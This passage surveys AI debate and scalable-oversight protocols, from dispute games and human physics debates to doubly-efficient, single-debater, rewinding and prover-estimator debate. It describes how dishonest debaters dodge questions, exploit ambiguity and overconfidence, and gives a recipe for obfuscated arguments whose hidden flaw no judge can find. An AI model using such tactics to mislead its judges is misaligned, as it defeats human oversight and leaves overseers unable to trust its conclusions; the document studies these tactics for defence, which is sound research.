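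RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and one processor per company, while developers of large models train on many processors at once. If both companies lie, the referee still accepts one of the wrong results. Verde also checks only that a company ran the training program the client specified. If that program produces a model that deceives its users, an honest company will reproduce the model exactly and win the dispute.

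### From programs to arguments

Some of this should transfer to debates in natural language. Narrowing a dispute to one step saves the judge time whatever the subject. Commitment also seems useful, since liars in the pixel experiment did better when they could stay uncommitted, and a debater who has to write out a whole argument before the opponent attacks it has less room to change it later. A written argument is less binding than a hash, though, because the debater can still claim to have meant something else.

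Spam can also be a problem in debate, as it is in dispute games. A dishonest debater who can raise a hundred objections with almost no effort may exhaust an honest one who has to research each reply. A penalty for every refuted claim could work like a deposit, but it would have to be large enough to deter spam without discouraging honest debaters from making claims they are only fairly sure of. Debate training does solve the problem of who checks claims, because one debater's reward depends on catching the other's errors.

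The final check is harder to transfer. *Refereed Learning* (2025) includes a result that seems to suit a judgement oracle. Whenever the judge would consult the oracle, both debaters report its answer instead. The judge accepts any answer they agree on, consults the oracle the first time they differ, and afterwards believes only the debater who was right, so the whole debate needs at most one query. But the proof assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If human raters would say yes four times out of five, an honest debater who reports "yes" fails the check one time in five, and the judge then trusts the liar for the rest of the debate. Asking several raters reduces this risk but takes more human time.

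The biggest gap is that nobody can rerun an argument. Two honest researchers can reach the same conclusion by different routes, so the first difference between their accounts may not be an error, and no equivalent of RepOps can force them to reason in the same order. Knowing that a conclusion is false also doesn't mean having a correct record to compare it with. A historian with a document that contradicts the conclusion of a long argument may still not know which of its forty inferences is wrong.

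## Human debaters and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When OpenAI tried debate on physics questions in 2019, some debaters knew that a conclusion was false but couldn't find the bad step. In *Writeup*, their account of that year's work, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why they used people. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong ones. Rules that make the physicist answer honestly might also work on an AI system that knows more physics than any person. If no rules work on people, training such a system to be honest will probably be hard too.

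### Physics puzzles before lay judges

In each debate, two people who understood the question defended different answers, one correct and the other clearly worse. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water, but the bubble makes it easy to argue otherwise.

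The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They deliberately set this high target because they were looking for a clear and systematic advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical one. The early debates, in free text of up to 350 characters per turn, didn't meet the target. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rushed through the judging, but the debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Later the team accepted only judges who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

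By August 2020 the team had trained some honest debaters and needed stronger opponents. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win.

### Tricks and the rules against them

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe how dishonest debaters exploited the format and how the team changed the rules in response:

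- Dishonest debaters dodged questions. One debater, asked whether uneven density in the ice would change the answer, pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The team replaced free text with structured claims. Both debaters state a few claims and object to the other's, the next round covers only one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.
- Some arguments consisted of true claims that were misleading when taken together, so there was no false claim to dispute. The team added a meta-debate question to every round, which asks whose answer is better given everything both sides have claimed. The honest debater can make that the subject of the next round.
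- A dishonest debater who got to choose the next topic could ask the same question forever and force a draw. Under the rule of recursion payments, choosing the topic costs a small part of the debater's score. A debater who knows where a mistake is pays a few times, reaches it and earns the payments back, while one who attacks a correct argument keeps paying for nothing.
- Overconfidence paid off. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the liar says 99.99%, the liar looks more accurate 98% of the time. Scoring rules fix this by making the size of an error matter. On a logarithmic score, the liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so honesty pays better on average.

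### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to handle. Honest debaters are sometimes vague too, because they can't define every term in 250 characters, so the judge can't simply punish vagueness. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, that its displacement therefore increases, and that the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

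Cross-examination removes this option. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment of each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute. The honest debater can attack the claim that is false under the meaning the copy gives or, if the copy's answers vary, show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the team suggested that the debater's teammate, having seen only the earlier part of the debate, could answer instead.

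The same rule extends what debate can settle in theory. The halving proof for PSPACE breaks down if the midpoint state is too large for Alice to write out. She can then only describe it vaguely, and she can change what she meant once Bob has picked a half. With cross-examination:

1. Bob asks a copy of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for a single bit of the state at any step he likes.
2. If the copies always agree, Alice has in effect fixed a complete record of the computation. Bob can follow it to one wrong step, and the judge reads only the few bits involved in that step.
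3. If the copies disagree, Bob repeats the question until the judge sees a contradiction.

This serves the same purpose as the committed histories in dispute games, but nobody has to write the history down. Alice can also commit to an exponentially long proof this way. Debate with cross-examination therefore covers NEXP, the problems where a "yes" has a proof that may take exponential time to check. One such proof is a completed sudoku with 2ⁿ squares.

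The result relies on unlimited computing power even more than the PSPACE theorem does, because Bob has to know what Alice would answer to exponentially many questions. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks debate and its rivals by what they can solve under optimal play. One reader objected that no physical machine could play such games optimally, and another replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum. Training may also be a problem, because a dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, although all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot agree on it privately. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium.

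### A flaw that neither debater can find

The rules so far depend on the honest debater knowing what to attack. Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further, and found that the honest debater may not know. Without friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where water flows faster, to argue that one pipe should have higher pressure and a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was the mistake.

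Under the team's rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater can often produce such arguments on purpose. They call them obfuscated arguments and give roughly this recipe:

1. Take the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
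3. Check that the subclaim would help your case if the judge accepted it wrongly, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

The arithmetic is exact in a version that uses formal logic. Let *F* be a false statement that Alice has to defend, and let *A* be a statement that is as likely to be true as false. Alice claims *A* and claims that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Otherwise, the first claim is false.

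Alice then supports *A* with a new coin-flip statement *B*. She claims that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. If *A* is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and if *A* is true, both are true. She supports the implication in the same way. Only one of the resulting four claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, as many as the ledger has leaves, and a critic who has to guess finds the false one about once in a million debates.

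Seeing Alice's activations wouldn't help Bob, because she doesn't know which claim is false either. The team's rules don't help much:

- Cross-examination catches a debater who changes the story, but Alice can answer every question consistently.
- Recursion payments let Bob choose where to look, but he pays for each guess.
- The team also had a rule that let a debater give the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Bob can use it to say that two claims can't both be right, which still leaves him to guess which one is wrong.

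### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. Its makers multiplied two large primes and kept them secret. A quick test shows that the number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, but doesn't reveal those factors, and nobody has published them.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself. She splits this into two claims, that there is no such factor below some number *X* and none above it, and chooses *X* so that the two look about equally likely to be true. Both debaters know that at least one of them is false. If Bob could reliably win by always telling which one to dispute, he could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand choices. Nobody knows a fast way to factor RSA-2048 on an ordinary computer.

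*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a larger version, in which Alice divides the range into many intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. If there are a million equally plausible intervals, a single guess gives Bob at most a two-in-a-million chance of picking a false one. Alice can write the claims with almost no effort and without knowing where the factors are.

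Bob can also make a positive case by pointing to the test and giving a proof that it works. The proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the lemma makes the test reliable. But Alice can respond exactly as Bob did to her, by saying that the proof contains a mistake somewhere and that she can't find it.

### The same evidence in both cases

The judge may face either of these debates:

- Alice gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Bob honestly says that it has a flaw he can't locate.
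- Alice gives a long argument for a true conclusion. Bob falsely says that it has a flaw he can't locate.

Suppose each argument has a million steps and the judge has time to check a thousand. Every step in the honest argument is correct. The obfuscated argument has a single hidden flaw, which the judge will miss in 99.9% of debates. Even a judge who makes no mistakes therefore has almost no evidence to tell the two arguments apart.

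A fixed policy doesn't solve this. Soundness fails if the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't show a flaw, because obfuscated arguments then win. If the judge instead rejects every argument too long to check, Bob can defeat true claims with a vague accusation, so completeness fails. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, keeps soundness but gives up some true but fragile arguments. It also gives up counterarguments. AISI lists as an open problem how to restore these and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation.

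Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers makes little difference when an argument has many steps. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics as trees of claims. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was about 100% versus 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they think is probably too much to ask of a layperson.

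### Can a judge learn to recognise them?

One objection is that obfuscated arguments look suspicious, as the RSA argument does. A proof that a primality test works is short enough to check completely, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than finding a factor of RSA-2048. If Alice can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano agree, and they don't expect this particular argument to defeat debate.

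The physics arguments are harder to dismiss. Debaters usually don't hold a belief because of the obfuscated argument they give for it, but honest experts also have to replace their intuitions with steps that a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments also tend to be long and to depend on every step, as do many honest ones.

In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes said that a complicated argument about mechanics might look suspicious because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A reader of the 2020 post suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may be unable to justify it to the judge.

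*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a cleverer test for the factoring case. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer, so if the copy confidently gives the wrong one, he has shown that Alice claims to know things she doesn't. The test works only if Bob can make up problems whose answers he knows and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. He can't do this for some problems, such as finding an input that a secure hash function turns into a fixed output. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". According to the reply, nobody had found a useful way to prove that the made-up problem and the real one are equally hard.

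The evidence from human debaters is also thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can make arguments whose flaw nobody can find. They wrote a number of obfuscated arguments and judged from reading them that people could get good at writing them with practice. They didn't systematically ask other experts to find the flaws, and they didn't report how often such arguments win. A handful of debates is weak support for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is a likely attractor in some settings, meaning that training may drift towards it.

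But the factoring example doesn't depend on those debates. If factoring is hard, arguments of this kind exist. It is still unclear how often a debater can build one for a question that matters, in a form that a judge wouldn't recognise. AI systems may be better than people at building such arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, describes avoiding the problem as an area of active research.

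### Equal debaters have the same problem

This can happen even when the dishonest debater has no more computing power than the honest one. Barnes argued both sides of the debate about the pipes, so the two debaters had the same knowledge and ability. They would also be equally matched in self-play.

A few extra rounds of splitting can offset a large increase in the honest debater's computing power. Each round requires Alice to produce only one new pair of subclaims, because the debate follows a single path, but it doubles the number of places where Bob may have to look. If Bob had a thousand times Alice's computing power, ten more rounds would cancel his advantage.

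The factoring problem is an extreme case, because a critic learns almost nothing until a factor turns up. A reply under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes milder obfuscation as common, for example when Alice must find the best of many options and stops searching early. A critic with more time can usually find a better option. In such cases, developers could give each side extra computing power in turn and see whether the verdict changes.

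A flawed argument is also harder to catch when fewer of its steps are wrong. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate over how many numbers in a very large range have some property. Both debaters know the total, but they can count exactly only over short stretches. Suppose Alice overstates the total by 1,000 and spreads the excess over a million stretches. About one stretch in a thousand then has a wrong count, so if Bob picks a stretch at random, he catches her about once in a thousand debates. If she overstates the total by 500,000, roughly half the stretches are wrong and he catches her about half the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if random checks would find any flaw in it, which requires the argument to be either small or robust enough to be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong.

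### Only what a checker could verify

The original hope was that AI debaters would have shortcuts for enormous problems and could spell out only the disputed part for a judge. Barnes and Christiano now call that hope "overly optimistic". They say that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited power whom nobody should trust, and Arthur is a king with polynomial time and a coin to toss. Merlin hands over one written proof, and Arthur checks it without asking any questions. A problem is in MA if two conditions hold:

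- When the answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with probability above 2/3.
- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof with probability below 1/3.

MA is like NP, except that the checker, Arthur, can make random choices. When Arthur can also consult human judgement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the class as problems where a polynomial number of human judgements is enough to verify a proposed solution and its written justification.

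The limit comes from what Bob can search. If he has enough computing power to go through every step of an argument, the debaters also have enough to write the whole argument down, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check it. Debate can then save a lot of human time, but it can't establish anything that such a checker couldn't. A reader proposed almost this arrangement, with both sides writing out their full arguments first and quoting from them during the debate. The response was that this is close to how debate would work in practice, but that it goes no further than MA.

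This limit matters because experts are often right to be 90% confident even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check to the same standard. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to report how well it did on each half of the training data, then split each half again. A reasonably efficient model won't have kept those records, and its opponent won't have them either.

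## An honest debater with less computing power than the liar

Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented doubly-efficient debate in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It stays within the limit Barnes and Christiano arrived at, covering only questions whose answers people could check given enough time. It aims to get the verdict they would reach by checking, but with very little of their time. The honest debater runs in polynomial time but must beat an opponent with unlimited computing power.

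### Three budgets

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit three things in each debate protocol: the honest debater's time, the judge's time, and the number of judge queries, which are questions the judge puts to human judgement. They set no limits on the liar, so completeness and soundness must hold against every possible opponent.

The 2018 theorem limited only the judge's time. Doubly-efficient debate also requires that the debaters run in polynomial time and that the number of judge queries grow more slowly than the input, or ideally not at all. Only the judge's queries go to people, so limiting them limits the human work needed for each training example.

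### Halving a program that asks people questions

Theorem 5.1 of the paper is about a program that takes *T* steps, uses *S* bits of memory and may consult the judgement oracle at any step. The program can be a set of written instructions for a language model. If every question to the oracle has a fixed answer, a debate can settle what the program returns with:

- debater time O(*T* log *T*), which means at most some fixed multiple of *T* log *T*,
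- judge time O(*S* log *T*),
- a constant number of judge queries, however large *T* is.

The debate is the halving game from the PSPACE proof, except that the judge may have to query human judgement to check the last step.

The theorem also states how much computation honest play requires. Alice runs the program once and keeps a record. Bob runs it over the first half of the disputed stretch and compares his result with Alice's result at the midpoint. If the two differ, he disputes the first half. Otherwise, he disputes the second. His runs take *T*/2 steps, then *T*/4, then *T*/8, and so on, for a total of less than *T*. The factor of log *T* comes from tracking the program's position in memory.

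The judge has to read about log *T* full memory states. If a million-step program keeps a long document in memory, the judge has to read about 20 copies of it. In a second protocol, Alice writes out every step at once, Bob points to one, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on. This reduces the judge's time to O(*l* log *T*), where *l* is the length of one question to the oracle.

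### A contract with one disputed sentence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts, where small mistakes can be expensive. The paper cites a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but gave himself enormous power by deliberately putting a few key phrases in state laws he drafted. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice.

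Suppose a contract has 20,000 sentences, and the instructions list three questions to ask about each one, such as whether it uses every defined term correctly. The contract passes only if all the answers are good. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice says that the contract passes. She writes out all 60,000 answers that she predicts a careful lawyer would give, with the text that each answer depends on.
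2. Bob works through the same 60,000 questions and points to one answer that he thinks the lawyer would reject.
3. A lawyer reads that sentence and any definitions it relies on, and answers the one question.
4. Alice wins if the lawyer agrees with her, and Bob wins otherwise.

At a minute per question, a full review would take 1,000 hours. The debate takes one minute of the lawyer's time.

Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' plan, the debate continues after training, but without the lawyer. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. The 60,000 answers are therefore needed every time the system reviews a contract, not just during training.

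### Why the liar's extra power doesn't help

Suppose Alice has unlimited computing power and says the contract passes, although it has a bad clause. The instructions determine the questions, and human judgement determines the answers, so there is exactly one correct transcript. That transcript ends in "fail" and Alice's ends in "pass", so at least one of her steps must be wrong. She can choose which step is wrong, but she can't add more steps for Bob to check, and rhetoric elsewhere in the transcript doesn't affect the verdict because the judge reads only the disputed step. Bob has enough computing power to check all 60,000 answers. If Bob is the liar, every step he could point to in Alice's transcript is correct, so he loses.

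The theorem applies only if Bob can check every entry in the ledger, and it guarantees that this is all he needs, however strong Alice is. If he has time to check only 1,000 of the million entries, he still loses 99.9% of debates.

It also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgement perfectly. If they can't, a gap in ability could matter again. Suppose an honest Alice predicts the lawyer correctly 99.9% of the time. About 60 of her 60,000 answers are then wrong, and a dishonest Bob who understands lawyers better can defeat a true claim by pointing to one of them. An honest Bob with the same accuracy has a similar problem when Alice lies once. About 61 answers look wrong to him, but only one is, and he can challenge only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

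Debaters may also exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong, a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as future work. More computing power would probably help a liar do this, for instance by letting Alice search for a harmful clause that lawyers misread.

### When people disagree

Lawyers don't all give the same answer, so the paper's main theorem lets each judgement be random with fixed odds. The debate changes in four ways:

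1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the transcript records a yes. One honestly random number is enough to make the result random, so neither debater can rig it alone.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares their answers with Alice's probability.
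4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one study out and says that three in four people would see such a flaw in it. Bob can stop her there, in which case Alice wins if close to three-quarters of the raters see the flaw.

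Bob can't reliably detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, and small errors can add up over a long program. The theorem therefore puts a condition on the program, called *K*-Lipschitz. If no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times δ. Two programs with 1,000 judgements each can be very different in this respect:

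- One puts the same question to 1,000 people and goes with the majority. If four in five people would say yes, *K* is about 3.
- The other asks 1,000 different questions and returns yes only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.9%, the program returns yes 37% of the time. At 99.8%, it does so only 14% of the time. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the judgements moves the result by 23 points, so *K* is at least 230.

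Debater time is O(*K*²*T* log *T*), and the number of judge queries is O(*K*²). The debate therefore saves human work only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*, or about 32 for a program of 1,000 steps. *K* is far too large in the second program. It is also far too large in the contract review once lawyers' answers are random, because every sentence has to pass.

A constant number of queries can also be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, a dispute takes about 20 million human answers even when *K* is 1. A tighter proof could probably reduce this a lot, but the current theorem only shows how the number of answers grows, so it can't be used to estimate how many raters to hire. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 3/5 chance of winning, so reducing the chance of a wrong verdict to one in a thousand would take a majority vote over roughly 230 debates.

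Brown-Cohen and colleagues have formalised this theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They did it mainly to learn Lean. The formal version takes its random numbers from outside the debate. Its constants also differ from the paper's, and they recommend trusting the formal version's. The check covers the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion, but it doesn't establish that real models predict people well enough to meet those assumptions.

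### Solutions that Alice has to find

So far the debaters have had a program to follow. Often they have only a goal, as when the researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves the plan to the model. Alice then writes down a proposed solution, here a plan with a justification for each part, and the debate is about a program that checks it. The budgets stay the same, except that *T* is now the time to check the solution. This covers the class NP when judgements are fixed and MA when they are random, in both cases with human judgement as an oracle.

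The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has the solution, and it limits only the computation she uses to defend it. If a solution exists but she can't find it, she loses a debate she should have won. Bob doesn't have this problem, because when no valid solution exists, anything Alice proposes fails at some step that he can find by checking. A win for Bob may therefore mean only that Alice couldn't find a solution.

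### When the transcript is too long to write

The largest demand on computing power is easy to miss because it comes from *T*, which counts steps that a person could judge. An AI system may reach the same answer in far fewer steps of its own.

One could object that some AI reasoning can't be split into such steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so a version of the reasoning that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer. But that can still be too long to write. An AI system might notice while reading the contract that two sentences contradict each other. To show that no two sentences do, Alice might have to compare every pair, or about 200 million pairs for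 20,000 sentences.

The post's more extreme example is a rule of thumb learned in training. A justification of it that people could judge might be about as long as the whole dataset. A guarantee that Alice needs only O(*T* log *T*) time doesn't help if *T* is that large.

The post shows that obfuscated arguments defeat an obvious way to save work, which is to let Alice argue in her own steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes. Suppose the argument has 1,000 AI steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. Alice would have to write only 2,000 steps instead of the full million, but Bob may have to expand all 1,000 AI steps to find the wrong one. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem only by making the honest side produce the whole transcript.

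### Debate without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal ability is too strong for doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side can be far weaker. The need for a truthful model is a real concern, because the theorems show that an honest strategy exists and wins, but they can't guarantee that training produces a model that follows it. Without such a model, both debaters might fail to mention the bad clause, and the judge wouldn't hear about it.

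Their alternative has one debater, Alice, and a judge who checks parts of her work at random. This approach can't work for every program. Suppose a program makes a million yes-or-no queries and returns whether the number of yes answers is odd. A single false answer reverses the result, and a judge who checks fewer than half of the answers at random will probably miss it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-debater protocol covers all programs that query a black box. They therefore need extra conditions, and study two.

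The first is robustness. A program is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false result, Alice then has to falsify more than that fraction, which gives random checks a good chance of catching her. The cheapest version has four steps:

1. Alice runs the program and commits to all the questions and answers with a Merkle tree, like the servers in a dispute game.
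2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the program, with those answers, returns the result she claims.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and Alice reveals them.
4. The judge puts those questions to human judgement and accepts if every answer matches.

If ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions and misses a lie at most 14% of the time. About 690 questions would bring that down to one in a thousand.

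Chen and colleagues also use a contract as their example, but the review described above isn't robust, because one bad sentence decides the result. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority, which helps with careless raters but not with this problem. If 101 lawyers answer each of the 60,000 questions, Alice can still hide a bad clause by falsifying 51 of about six million answers. The judge would then need more than 240,000 answers, four times as many as putting every question to one lawyer would take. The robustness condition suits tasks where many judgements each count a little, such as a review of hundreds of studies in which no small group decides the outcome. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

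The second condition is algebraic and requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the judge can query the oracle at one random point, compare the answer with Alice's record, and almost certainly notice if the record is false. The program doesn't have to be robust. This could work for a database, which has a standard conversion into polynomial form. It's hard to see how it could work for human judgement, because the random point would almost never correspond to a question that a person could read.

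### Rewinding one debater

The versions of these protocols that need less computing depend on cryptography, so they work only against liars who run in polynomial time. A liar with enough computing power to find two records with the same hash could commit to one and later reveal the other. Chen and colleagues also have a version without cryptography that works against unlimited liars, but its judge's computing time grows with the number of questions in the program.

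*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this tradeoff by using the judge's control over the computer on which Alice runs. The judge saves her state after she has worked out her record, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. Alice never knows what else the judge has asked, so she can't adapt her answers, which has the same effect as fixing the record in advance. Guan and colleagues see the reliance on cryptography as a growing risk. They cite recent AI-discovered results that are still under review. If correct, these results refute the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about hard problems, and give a subexponential algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

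The table compares the protocols, leaving out constant and most logarithmic factors. *n* is the length of the input and output, *q* is the number of queries the program makes, *D* is the length of its longest chain of steps, and *d* is the number of rounds in which queries depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Judge queries | Judge time | Strongest liar | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
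| Debate, fixed judgements | constant | *l* log *T* | unlimited | one honest debater |
| Debate, random judgements | *K*² | *K*² + *l* log *T* | unlimited | one honest debater, small *K* |
| One debater, no cryptography | *d*/ε | *d*(ε*qD* + 1/ε + *n*) | unlimited | robust program |
| One debater, cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | polynomial time | robust program |
| One debater, algebraic oracle | 1 | *n* | polynomial time | low-degree oracle |
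| One debater, rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n*, after one-time preparation | unlimited | robust program, full rewinding |

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol, using a classifier like the judge in the 2018 pixel experiment as the oracle. The program showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and returned whether most of them pointed to a given digit. To keep the chance of accepting a false result at about one in a trillion, the judge needed 76 queries when the program used 256 views and 80 when it used 67 million. For the larger programs, Alice's work took about 60 times as long as running the program.

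This was a favourable test, because a majority vote is about as robust as a program can be and the team selected images with a clear majority. A liar would have had to falsify roughly 30% of the answers to change the result. The guarantee also fails if Alice can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write files or send messages has such a place unless developers restore everything it can reach.

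### Fairness without an opponent

With only one debater, fairness between players, such as who speaks first or who has more computing power, no longer matters. The remaining question is whether the protocol favours the truth. In the protocols for robust programs, an honest Alice always gets a true result accepted, and there is no Bob to defeat her with vague accusations or a flood of objections.

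But an honest Bob was also useful, because he read all 60,000 answers and pointed the lawyer to the one bad clause. A random sample of 200 answers would miss it 99.7% of the time. A second debater therefore helps most when one error matters, while using a single debater is safer if developers can't trust either model to report errors. Removing the opponent doesn't help a weak but honest Alice much, since she still has to produce the full transcript.

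Both approaches also need instructions that people would accept as the right way to do the task. Chen and colleagues leave open how a judge could verify work that nobody knows how to describe as a program.

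## A critic who estimates probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making the honest side write out everything a person would need to check. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026, returns to the less demanding method of splitting a claim repeatedly and following a single path. It makes the critic's task easier because the critic, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than identify which one is false. Alice gains from a subclaim only if she can tell whether his estimate is too high or too low.

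Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put everything into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the author knows where. The reviewer can still say that each part is doubtful, and the author can't show that any of those doubts is unreasonable without good tests.

### A round of the debate

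Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims. A rule agreed in advance, such as "most of them must be true", turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
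2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His later probabilities can depend on how the earlier subclaims turn out.
3. The protocol draws a yes or no for each subclaim using Bob's probabilities and combines the draws with the agreed rule. If the result is yes more often than Bob's earlier probability implies, that probability was too low. Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
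4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.

After *d* rounds, the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. The person's answer takes the place of the draw, and it is the only human judgement the debate needs. If Bob said 70% and the person says yes, Alice gains 0.3 if she called Bob's estimate too low, loses 0.3 if she called it too high, and gets nothing if she called it about right. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

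The last round counts in full, and each earlier round counts 1/ρ as much as the one after it, where ρ measures how fragile an argument may be. Alice also gets a small bonus of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if her answer to the main question matches a yes or no that the protocol draws at random using Bob's first probability.

### One hidden flaw among a hundred subclaims

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. The argument about the factors of RSA-2048 works similarly. Under the older rules, Bob has to choose one subclaim to attack, so he has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the false one.

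Now Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 99%. Alice picks a subclaim and has to name a direction:

- If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in the 99% of cases where the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 in the 1% where it is false. On average she gains nothing.
- If she says "too high", the gains and losses are reversed, and the average is still zero.

Alice also gets no bonus, because her answer is yes and Bob's first probability never produces a yes. To do better, she would need some idea of where the flaw is. If she had one, Bob could get it by consulting a copy of her when he sets his probabilities.

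Bob's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If the protocol drew the 100 answers independently, each with a 1/100 chance of being false, all of them would be true 37% of the time, and Alice could exploit the conflict with his 0% for the main claim. His probabilities can therefore depend on earlier answers. He gives the first subclaim a 1/100 chance of being false. If it turns out true, he gives the second a 1/99 chance, and so on, until the last is certain to be false if the first 99 are true. Every draw then contains exactly one false subclaim, which agrees with his 0%.

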